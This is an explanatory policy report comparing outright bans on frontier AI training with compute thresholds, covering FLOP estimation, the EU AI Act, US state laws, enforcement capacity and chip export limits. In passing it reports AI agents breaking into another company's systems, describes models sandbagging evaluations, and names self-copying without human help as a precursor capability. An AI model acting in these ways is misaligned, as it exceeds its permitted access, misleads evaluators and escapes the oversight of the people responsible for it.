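# Enforcing Limits on Frontier AI Training: Outright Bans Compared with Compute Thresholds

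## What the two kinds of rule are and what enforcing them requires

Frontier AI training is the computation that produces the most capable AI models of its day. Developers feed text, code and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model performs well. A government can limit this training by forbidding it, which is usually called a ban. It can also allow training but require developers to notify someone, obtain a licence or accept monitoring for training runs above a certain size, which is usually called a threshold regime. People disagree about which of the two a government could enforce, let alone a group of governments that distrust one another.

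By late 2026, calls for limits went much further than the law. European law attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and American state laws set the threshold at 10^26, but none of them caps the size of a training run. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to prohibit superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms humans in all areas, and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, covers both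 the American effort and a British bill with the same aim. President Trump said in a speech quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

People who want limits disagree about which ones would work. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, published an outline for legislation that includes risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports both that view and Casar's reply that only a ban will do. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that governments define thresholds for the automation of AI research and act only once a company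 crosses one. It also calls for faster work on technology that distrustful parties could use to check on each other. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that states could already monitor and enforce an outright ban, but may lose the ability within a few years.

### Measuring a training run

Most proposed limits, including bans, rely on the size of a training run, measured in total FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Training differs from inference, which means running an already trained model to get outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can do both.

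For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, which adds 4N. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data:

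C = 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That run sits a tenth below the European line. With about 16.7 trillion tokens the same developer would reach it.

If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, N in the formula should count only that fraction. The formula also leaves out the later stage of training in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. If a statute uses the term "training compute" without defining which computation counts, a large part of the total could be disputed.

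C can also be calculated from the hardware. Analysts express a stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training, and a large run might use 40% of that. The run above then needs roughly 260,000 chip-days, such as 10,000 H100-equivalents for 26 days or 1,000 for most of a year. An inspector can compute C from N and D with the developer's records, or from the number of chips and the hours they ran without them. If the two figures disagree, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

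### Four choices inside "ban or threshold"

The phrase "ban versus threshold" conflates four separate choices: what to measure, where to set the limit, what to allow beyond it, and which exemptions to grant.

A rule can base its limit on an input, such as FLOP or chips, or on the finished system's capabilities, the developer's intended use, or the resulting harm. The choice of measure does not determine how strict the rule is. One draft treaty would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, while the European rules set a compute threshold ten times higher and impose extra duties above it instead of a ban. A training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore be illegal under the draft treaty, but in Europe its size alone would not trigger the extra duties.

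A comprehensive ban prohibits every instance of the activity it names, so its scope depends on how that activity is defined. A ban on "training above 10^24 FLOP" does not cover smaller runs, so it contains a compute threshold, and an inspector has to measure runs against it just as under a licensing scheme. A permissive regime, which allows training subject to notification, licence or conditions, can also prohibit the largest runs. Some proposals combine the two, with a monitored threshold above which training needs approval and a higher, strict threshold above which nobody may train.

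Exemptions make a rule much harder to enforce. If a rule forbids runs above some size except for safety research, an inspector has to establish a run's purpose as well as its size, and can't determine the purpose by counting chips.

### Precise rules and simple limits

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice, between bright-line rules and standards. Anyone can tell from a few observable facts whether a bright-line rule, such as a speed limit, has been broken. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", requires a judgement about circumstances. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers work out in advance what a rule allows, while courts decide what a standard allows afterwards, case by case. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work each time a judge, or a company deciding how to behave, has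 to apply one.

If a rule costs an extra F to write and saves s each time someone applies it, it is cheaper once n × s exceeds F, where n is the number of applications. Kaplow's argument therefore depends mostly on how often people apply the rule. Speeding is common and its cases are much alike, so a numerical speed limit saves many times the extra cost of writing it.

Only a handful of companies attempt the largest frontier training runs, so n is small, and the technology changes so quickly that lawmakers would have to incur F again every year or two. Both facts favour a standard. But n should also include all the smaller developers who need to know whether the law applies to them, and most of them can check a compute figure in a minute. The analysis also assumes a court whose rulings both sides accept, and a harm that a late ruling can still deter or remedy. Two rival states have no such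 court, and a ruling after the fact is worth very little if the harm is the kind that advocates of prohibition fear.

A common complaint about compute thresholds is that they catch harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. This complaint is about how finely a law distinguishes between cases, which Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates from the question of when someone supplies the detail. A compute cap with a dozen exemptions written in advance is still a rule in Kaplow's sense, though it is no longer a bright line.

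Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy, considered in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why the armies of the Second World War did not use gas against each other. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces long passages from the book. The armies could have settled on partial limits, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these might even have been fairer. But "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and when, and each side could only guess which version the other had in mind. "No gas" was simple enough to need no explanation. A side could follow the rule without interpreting anything, and one gas shell was enough to show that the other side had broken it.

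Schelling's argument depends on its setting, in which enemies bargained tacitly, through their actions, with little room for detail and perhaps one chance to arrive at the same limit. Only the threat of retaliation in kind enforced that limit. He granted that negotiators with enough time and legal help could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. But he thought open talks suffer from too many options, which is why a standard contract helps people buying a house.

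Less of this carries over to AI than advocates of a ban might hope. A rule of "no training" would outlaw even spam filters, and hardly anyone proposes it, so every realistic limit on AI training is a form of "some gas". A round power of ten can still give negotiators a place to stop, much like Schelling's lines of latitude, which are arbitrary but appear on everybody's map. But nothing physical happens at 10^25 FLOP, and a run just above the line looks like a run just below it. Soldiers also notice gas, whereas a rival government may not know that a training run is under way.

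### Bans defined by their outcome

Instead of setting a compute threshold, a law could ban AI systems defined by the outcome people fear. A corporate lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies criticized this approach in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that matches humans at most tasks. She argued that if a law defines the forbidden system as one that could lead to human extinction, the only conclusive proof of a breach is the extinction, after which no one is left to prosecute. Ordinary criminal law tolerates vague terms because society survives a wrong verdict, but this law would have to act on something that happens before the extinction.

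She pointed to fields where it already does. European data-protection law allows fines for inadequate security even when nobody meant any harm, and American export law penalises the unlicensed supply of restricted software regardless of intent. Her nuclear examples are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg for 300 km. None of these is a treaty prohibition, so they are a little looser than she makes them sound. The two weights are planning figures that international inspectors use for the amount that might suffice for a bomb, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export arrangement. The examples still show that officials can organise controls around measurable precursors.

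She also dislikes compute caps. She expects policymakers to choose compute because it is the easiest thing to measure, and company lawyers to then advise on how to stay legal while building the same system. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being informative once people aim at it. She compared it to multinationals that avoid perhaps 80% of what a tax law intended them to pay. The developer in the earlier example could train a nearly identical model on 16 trillion tokens, report 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and stay under 10^25. She would prefer to ban precursor capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and run without human help, with strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent or carelessness.

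One commenter doubted that many proposals take the form she attacked, since most AGI bans that commenter had heard of use training compute or chip counts. She conceded that her claim was too broad and that a hard limit on chips, unlike a ban on "extinction-risk AI", is workable, though people could get around it. Another commenter thought precise rules could fail too, and cited the American assault-weapons ban, which listed features of rifles that had little to do with how deadly they were. He preferred a list of forbidden acts plus a catch-all for anything similar, backed by the great powers. She answered that company lawyers work from the written text, and a catch-all gives them plenty of room to argue. She seems right on that narrow point for domestic law, but it is less clear for agreements between states, where the parties interpret the agreement themselves.

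*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, defines superintelligence as either AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets the first test higher, at AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". If a statute used the summary's words, a prosecutor could arguably bring cases over models already on sale. The release's words would require a court to decide what a domain is and how many make "most".

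Strictly speaking, the bill avoids the lawyer's main objection. Both halves of the definition concern what a system is able to do, so an official could in principle establish a breach before any catastrophe, but only with a system to test. Nobody can say with confidence before a run begins whether the result will exceed humans in most domains, so a developer cannot know whether the run is legal. In the summary, the new department supervises the destruction of superintelligence, which assumes that somebody has already built it. Liability is also softer than the lawyer wanted, since the prison terms apply to people who break the law recklessly, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and recklessness is a judgement about a state of mind.

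The pause in the same bill instead covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the head of the department would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A developer can apply that test before training begins. The part of the bill that could stop a training run in advance is therefore a compute threshold and, like any compute threshold, it can be gamed.

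### Finding, judging, responding

Enforcing any of these rules requires finding the conduct, judging that it is a breach, and then responding.

Miotti makes a fairly strong case in Persuasion that the chips and data centres used for frontier training can be found. Advanced chips come almost entirely from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Large data centres draw as much power as a small city, and the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to track the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. These methods locate buildings and chips but do not show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. They may also miss hidden capacity, meaning chips or facilities unknown to the verifier that could be used to break the rule. Miotti himself expects monitoring to fail eventually, as algorithmic progress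 reduces the compute needed for a given capability and shrinks the industrial footprint of training.

His proposal is least detailed on how to judge compliance. He describes superintelligence as vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower national security institutions, but he gives no measurable line. His monitors would see only inputs, so somebody would have to write a rule connecting those inputs to the capabilities he wants to prohibit. The obvious candidate is a limit on compute or chips. An inspector with access to the records or the machines could then judge compliance by calculation. Without such a limit, two governments could look at the same data centre and honestly disagree about whether it breaks the agreement.

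The possible responses depend on who is enforcing the rule. Under the American bill, the department could order a system offline, the government could seize assets, and a company could lose its authorisation to operate. Between states, Miotti suggests export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Any response has to take effect within the breakout time, which is how long a party needs to obtain the forbidden system after deciding to break the rule. With data and code ready, 10,000 H100-equivalents would finish the 9 × 10^24 run in 26 days, and 100,000 would need less than three. Sanctions usually take months to have an effect, and by then the finished model is a file of about 200 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a memory stick.

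## Compute thresholds in European and American law

The European Union's AI Act and the American state laws now in force use compute to identify which developers have to answer questions. This is a more modest aim than stopping a training run within its breakout time.

### From 10^25 FLOP to a legal duty

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently, and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk". The companies that put these models on the market, called providers, must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Article 51* classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials would struggle to prove this for each model, so the article presumes that a model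 has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

Crossing the compute threshold is therefore evidence of systemic risk, which a provider can rebut. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply if its arguments fail. The Commission's guidelines tie the argument to the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

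Providers will probably find this right of rebuttal more useful over time, because the category is meant for the most advanced models, and those keep improving while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed. A developer that first crosses the threshold in late 2026 will be far behind the leaders and can argue strongly that its model does not belong in the category. Each time a provider makes this argument, the Commission has to assess the model's capabilities, which the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

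The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using separate criteria listed in the Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. In the terms of the rules-and-standards debate, Europe has a standard with a bright-line threshold as a first test. Most providers only need to check the threshold, but it isn't conclusive for models on either side of it.

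The duty to notify can begin before training does, since a developer usually knows in advance how large a run will be. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, a developer has a rough design and an upper limit on its chips three to twelve months before training. In the last two weeks or so, it has fixed the configuration and committed the hardware, and the study argues that the duty should start then. Large runs take two to six months, so the Commission could learn of a run well before there is a model to test.

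### Whether to move the line

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Commission drafts and that Parliament and the member states can block. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the Act.

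Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They wanted it to cover the ten or twenty most advanced models, and they expected 10^25 to cover far more, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 by August 2026 was extremely uncertain, ranging from a few dozen to about 2,000. But they estimated that a 10^25 run costs roughly $7 million, which many companies can afford, and computing gets cheaper every year.

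A regulator that wants to catch every model above a fixed level of capability has to lower its compute threshold over time, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach that level with less compute. One that wants to watch only the leading developers has to raise it, because the compute used in their training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. The AI Act doesn't clearly choose between these aims, but it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests the second. On that reading, the threshold should already have been raised.

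Erben and colleagues also considered setting the threshold automatically, for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would spare the Commission a political decision every year or two, but leading companies could move the threshold by choosing which runs to disclose, and their smaller competitors couldn't plan for it. They preferred continuous assessment by an expert office.

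### What counts towards the total

Lawyers and engineers still have to agree on which computation counts toward the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) quotes a passage from the Act's preamble that counts all computation meant to improve a model before its release. The passage names pre-training (the long main run on general data), fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that another model writes).

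Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute toward a threshold. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that developers fine-tune too often to keep measuring it. Erben and colleagues would count all compute that directly changes the released model's parameters, but would leave out general-purpose synthetic data. The compute behind a synthetic training example can vary widely, because a developer might generate ten answers or a hundred to keep one. One public data set drew on 17 models, many from companies that do not disclose their compute.

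The choice can decide a case. The 9 × 10^24 FLOP run from the previous section stays below the European line if only pre-training counts, and with another 1% for fine-tuning it still does. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on later training, by an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. With that split the same developer's total would be

9 × 10^24 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 × 10^25 FLOP

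and it would have to notify.

The European Commission uses a lower threshold to judge whether a model is general-purpose at all. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set this threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. This number, too, is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is too narrow to qualify. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" but defends its use because small developers can check it easily. The guidelines do not bind providers or the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce it.

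A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the company doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models. A company that passes the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the extra duties for such models, including notification, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes.

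Because the limit is relative, the more compute the original model took, the more a modifier can use without becoming a provider. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier can use up to 2 × 10^25, although a new model trained with that amount would meet the presumption. A modifier that doesn't know the original figure can use only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so developers that keep their compute secret make the limit stricter for everybody who builds on their work.

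### What a regulator can check

Two problems face an inspector: a company may declare too little compute, or it may not declare a run at all.

For declared runs, Erben and colleagues recommend asking for both of the calculations described earlier. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed count that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. Across models, however, the two methods can differ by a factor of two even when everyone is honest, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. A developer near the 10^25 threshold could therefore produce estimates of 6 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 in good faith. This matters little for the leading companies, whose runs are far above the threshold, but a lot for anyone who designs a model to stay just under it.

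The comparison also fails if a developer falsifies both sets of inputs consistently, so it helps to have a figure from someone else. Energy use can supply a third estimate, though it too comes from the provider unless the inspector obtains it elsewhere. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft keep billing records that show how many chips a customer rented, how those chips were connected and for how long. These records give an upper bound on the computing power the customer used for training. They don't help much if the developer owns its data centres, and a customer could evade this check by splitting a run between several clouds. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the study found it unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand such data.

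Undeclared training runs are harder to detect. The study suggests that cloud companies could identify their large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and that regulators could map large clusters using public reports, chip sales and satellite images. Inspectors could also estimate training compute from test scores and investigate any model that performs too well for its declared compute. A high score wouldn't prove that a company hid compute, though, because better training methods can produce the same result. Protected whistleblowers might settle such cases, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act, has since opened a channel for them. Tamper-resistant logging on the chips would provide much stronger proof, but the technology wasn't ready when the study appeared.

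The Commission has less to find than a treaty inspector, who would have to look for training runs anywhere in the world. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the Commission needs to find only the models that people in Europe can use. A company can hardly hide a product that it is selling. However, a very capable model that its developer keeps for internal use may escape the strongest remedies, which consist of taking a product off the market.

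### The first months of enforcement

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). None of the powers listed in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* would let the Commission forbid a training run. The document describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step, with formal powers reserved for cases where these are not enough.

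The AI Office has a small staff for the task. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has 36 people, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. An office of that size could plausibly follow ten or twenty models closely but could not follow hundreds, which is the practical argument for a higher threshold.

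The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first required developers of some of the most advanced models to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The second required more than 30 other companies, which had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks, to supply those summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

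The Commission has not named the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said it left some developers out because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Mondaq's description does not mention the size of any company's training run. The compute threshold seems to have sorted companies without much dispute, and the arguments are now about what companies above it have to do.

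The Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the Commission was still reviewing replies by mid-October and that the requests do not in themselves establish any breach.

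A large fine would also be politically risky. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Researchers and campaign groups, including Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, had urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Touzet thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years, but the Commission has so far spent that period asking questions.

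### The American threshold

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to tell the federal government about planned or ongoing work on models above that threshold, describe how they protected the trained models' parameters from theft, and share the results of safety tests. Like the European rules, the order did not prohibit any training runs.

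A second provision required companies to report the location and size of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of its maximum speed, such a cluster would take 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the hardware threshold matched the training threshold fairly well, and an official with a list of the clusters would have known where to look for unreported runs. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. No state law covers cloud companies and data centres across the country as the order did.

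California put the compute figure, 10^26 FLOP, into a statute later that year. Its law, SB 53, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial changes by the developer. Developers above the threshold that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Those with less revenue have lighter duties, mainly to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. The law does not require an outside audit.

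New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts the same compute and revenue figures. It exempts academic research at universities and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also uses 10^26 FLOP.

Penalties differ much more than thresholds. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, and New York allows up to $3 million for repeated violations. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million. If a 10^25 training run costs $7 million, a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, so one Californian penalty is less than 2% of the computing cost. The fine alone is unlikely to change a company's plans, though the company might still fear the publicity or penalties for multiple violations.

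The state laws are closer than the European one to a bright-line rule for which models are covered. California has no procedure for exempting a large model that its developer shows to be harmless, or for designating a small one as dangerous. But for the models it covers, the law relies on a framework that the developer writes itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only when such capabilities came together with long-range autonomy, though it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute was about the meaning of the framework, which OpenAI can revise, and did not depend on how much compute the model used.

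### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of thresholds like these. They argue that compute tends to rise with a model's capability, and capability with the harm the model could do. Developers can estimate compute before a run begins, calculating it costs almost nothing, and a third party such as a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so small companies fall below the threshold without needing an exemption. Pistillo and colleagues, who approach the question as lawyers, also defend compute as a first screen.

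Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. They would use a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, and evaluations to determine which safeguards each model needs. A regulator could require precautions based on compute alone, provided that it lifts them if they prove unnecessary. Europe's presumption fits this advice quite well. A cap does not, since it would rely entirely on compute and would leave no model above the limit to evaluate if the limit proved too strict.

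Critics reply that compute is becoming a cruder proxy for capability. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher whose objections Erben and colleagues try to answer, argued in 2024 that the link between the two has become unpredictable and that small models often beat larger ones. Several techniques contribute to this trend.

Fine-tuning and similar improvements after the main run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite. On those figures, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at an extra cost of perhaps 1%. Their proposal to count only pre-training therefore leaves out the computation that adds the most capability per FLOP. They have a practical reason, since thousands of people fine-tune models and nobody could track them all, but the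 proposal still leaves a large gap.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, makes it harder to decide which compute to count. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute, so a capable system can fall well below the threshold if the law counts only the small model's own training. If the law also counts the large model's training, almost any model that learned from another's outputs might exceed the threshold. The European preamble seems to require a compromise, counting only the compute that generated the outputs, but a developer that bought the data or found it online may be unable to supply that figure.

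A user can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute for inference, for instance by having it reason at length or choose the best of many attempts. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the purpose of a threshold for developers because it happens after release. Their approach is reasonable for a law about products but less suitable for one meant to prevent a capability from existing, since a model trained below the threshold could reach the forbidden level on a large enough cluster without further training.

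Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, added a prominent example in 2025 when it concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had focused on improving the model after pre-training. Erben and colleagues had named this kind of development as one of two ways their approach could fail. They wrote that compute thresholds would stop working as an early warning if companies kept reusing the same base models and improving them cheaply. They had not yet seen signs of this, but GPT-5 looks like at least a partial case.

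How much Epoch's finding weakens a compute threshold depends on how a government uses the threshold. The finding concerns how compute ranks two models, and a filter can rank models badly and still work, as long as all the dangerous ones fall above it. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run would still work if compute ranked the top models quite badly. A threshold close to the frontier would not, and the American threshold is ten times higher than the European one, which puts it closer to the frontier. The finding is a more serious problem for a cap on training, because a developer that had reached the cap could keep improving its model for quite some time with methods that add little to its total compute.

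### Capabilities or companies instead

Regulators could instead base rules on what models can do. The EU can already do this by designating models that fall below its compute threshold, and Erben and colleagues examined a more systematic version that would use scores on standard tests. Scores change with the phrasing of the questions, and most tests cover a narrow field. Developers can also train or instruct a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the model that inspectors test may differ from the one that customers get. Combining many tests into one score would broaden coverage but would not prevent sandbagging.

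Timing is the larger obstacle to limiting training itself. A capability threshold can govern a model's release or the next round of training, but, like the superintelligence definition in the Sanders–Casar bill, it can't determine in advance whether a training run is legal. Heim and Koessler accept that capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute, and would consider them at the second stage, after regulators have used compute to identify which models to examine.

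Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that the duties should instead attach to companies whose annual spending on AI research and development passes some large sum. A regulator would look at the company's security, its internal use of models and its overall handling of risk. It would no longer matter which computation belongs to which model, so the disputes over distillation, synthetic data and fine-tuning would mostly disappear. Spending also appears in audited accounts, which are harder to falsify than a developer's own estimate of its FLOP. California and New York have gone part of the way with their revenue test, but revenue is a weaker measure than spending because a well-funded laboratory can train an enormous model while earning almost no money.

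Regulation that targets particular companies seems better suited than a compute threshold alone to supervising the handful of companies at the frontier. It is weaker against newcomers and against a company that makes a published model dangerous at little cost. It also cannot replace a compute figure in a ban or a cap, because an inspector can use a list of companies to decide whom to visit but not to determine which runs are too large.

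## Performance limits on exported AI chips

Crossing a European or American compute threshold mostly means more paperwork, so few developers have had a strong reason to stay below one. American limits on chip exports to China are a better test of how companies respond to technical limits, because a chip that exceeds them can cost its maker billions of dollars in sales. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has twice had a new compliant product ready within a month or two of a new limit. The government took 12 months to respond the first time and 18 months the second.

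### The 2022 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the first limits on 7 October 2022. Under its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and officials were to refuse most applications by default. BIS wanted to keep the chips out of weapons design, military planning and surveillance. It also noted that China's merging of civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell what an item is for. Officials can apply a performance limit without knowing a chip's intended use.

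A chip needed a licence if it reached limits on both processing speed and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so BIS multiplied the speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits, and set the limit for the result at 4,800. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the bandwidth limit as 600 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth matters because developers split a large model across many chips, which have to exchange results constantly.

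Nvidia's A100, then the standard training chip, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 also exchanges 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions for restriction. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, which has the same processing speed, and therefore the same score of 4,992, but exchanges only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could sell it freely because it didn't meet the second condition. Nvidia then made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. It scored more than three times the speed limit, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900.

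DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula from the first section gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's training run took about two months. Its engineers had written software that made better use of the slower links between chips. BIS had restricted link speed, which matters for training, but good engineers could partly compensate for the limit.

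### Total performance and density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), used total processing performance (TPP), which is again speed multiplied by bit length. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, regardless of its interconnect speed. This ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and the H800.

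BIS also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this was meant to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power. For example, a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 7.5. If a designer cuts it in half, each piece has a TPP of 3,000, which is below the 4,800 threshold, but its density is still 7.5. Each piece would still need a licence, because the rule requires one for a chip with a density of 5.92 or more and a TPP of 1,600 or more.

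A second tier covered weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, it applied to chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. To maximize speed while staying outside both tiers, a designer had to make a large chip with a TPP just under 2,400.

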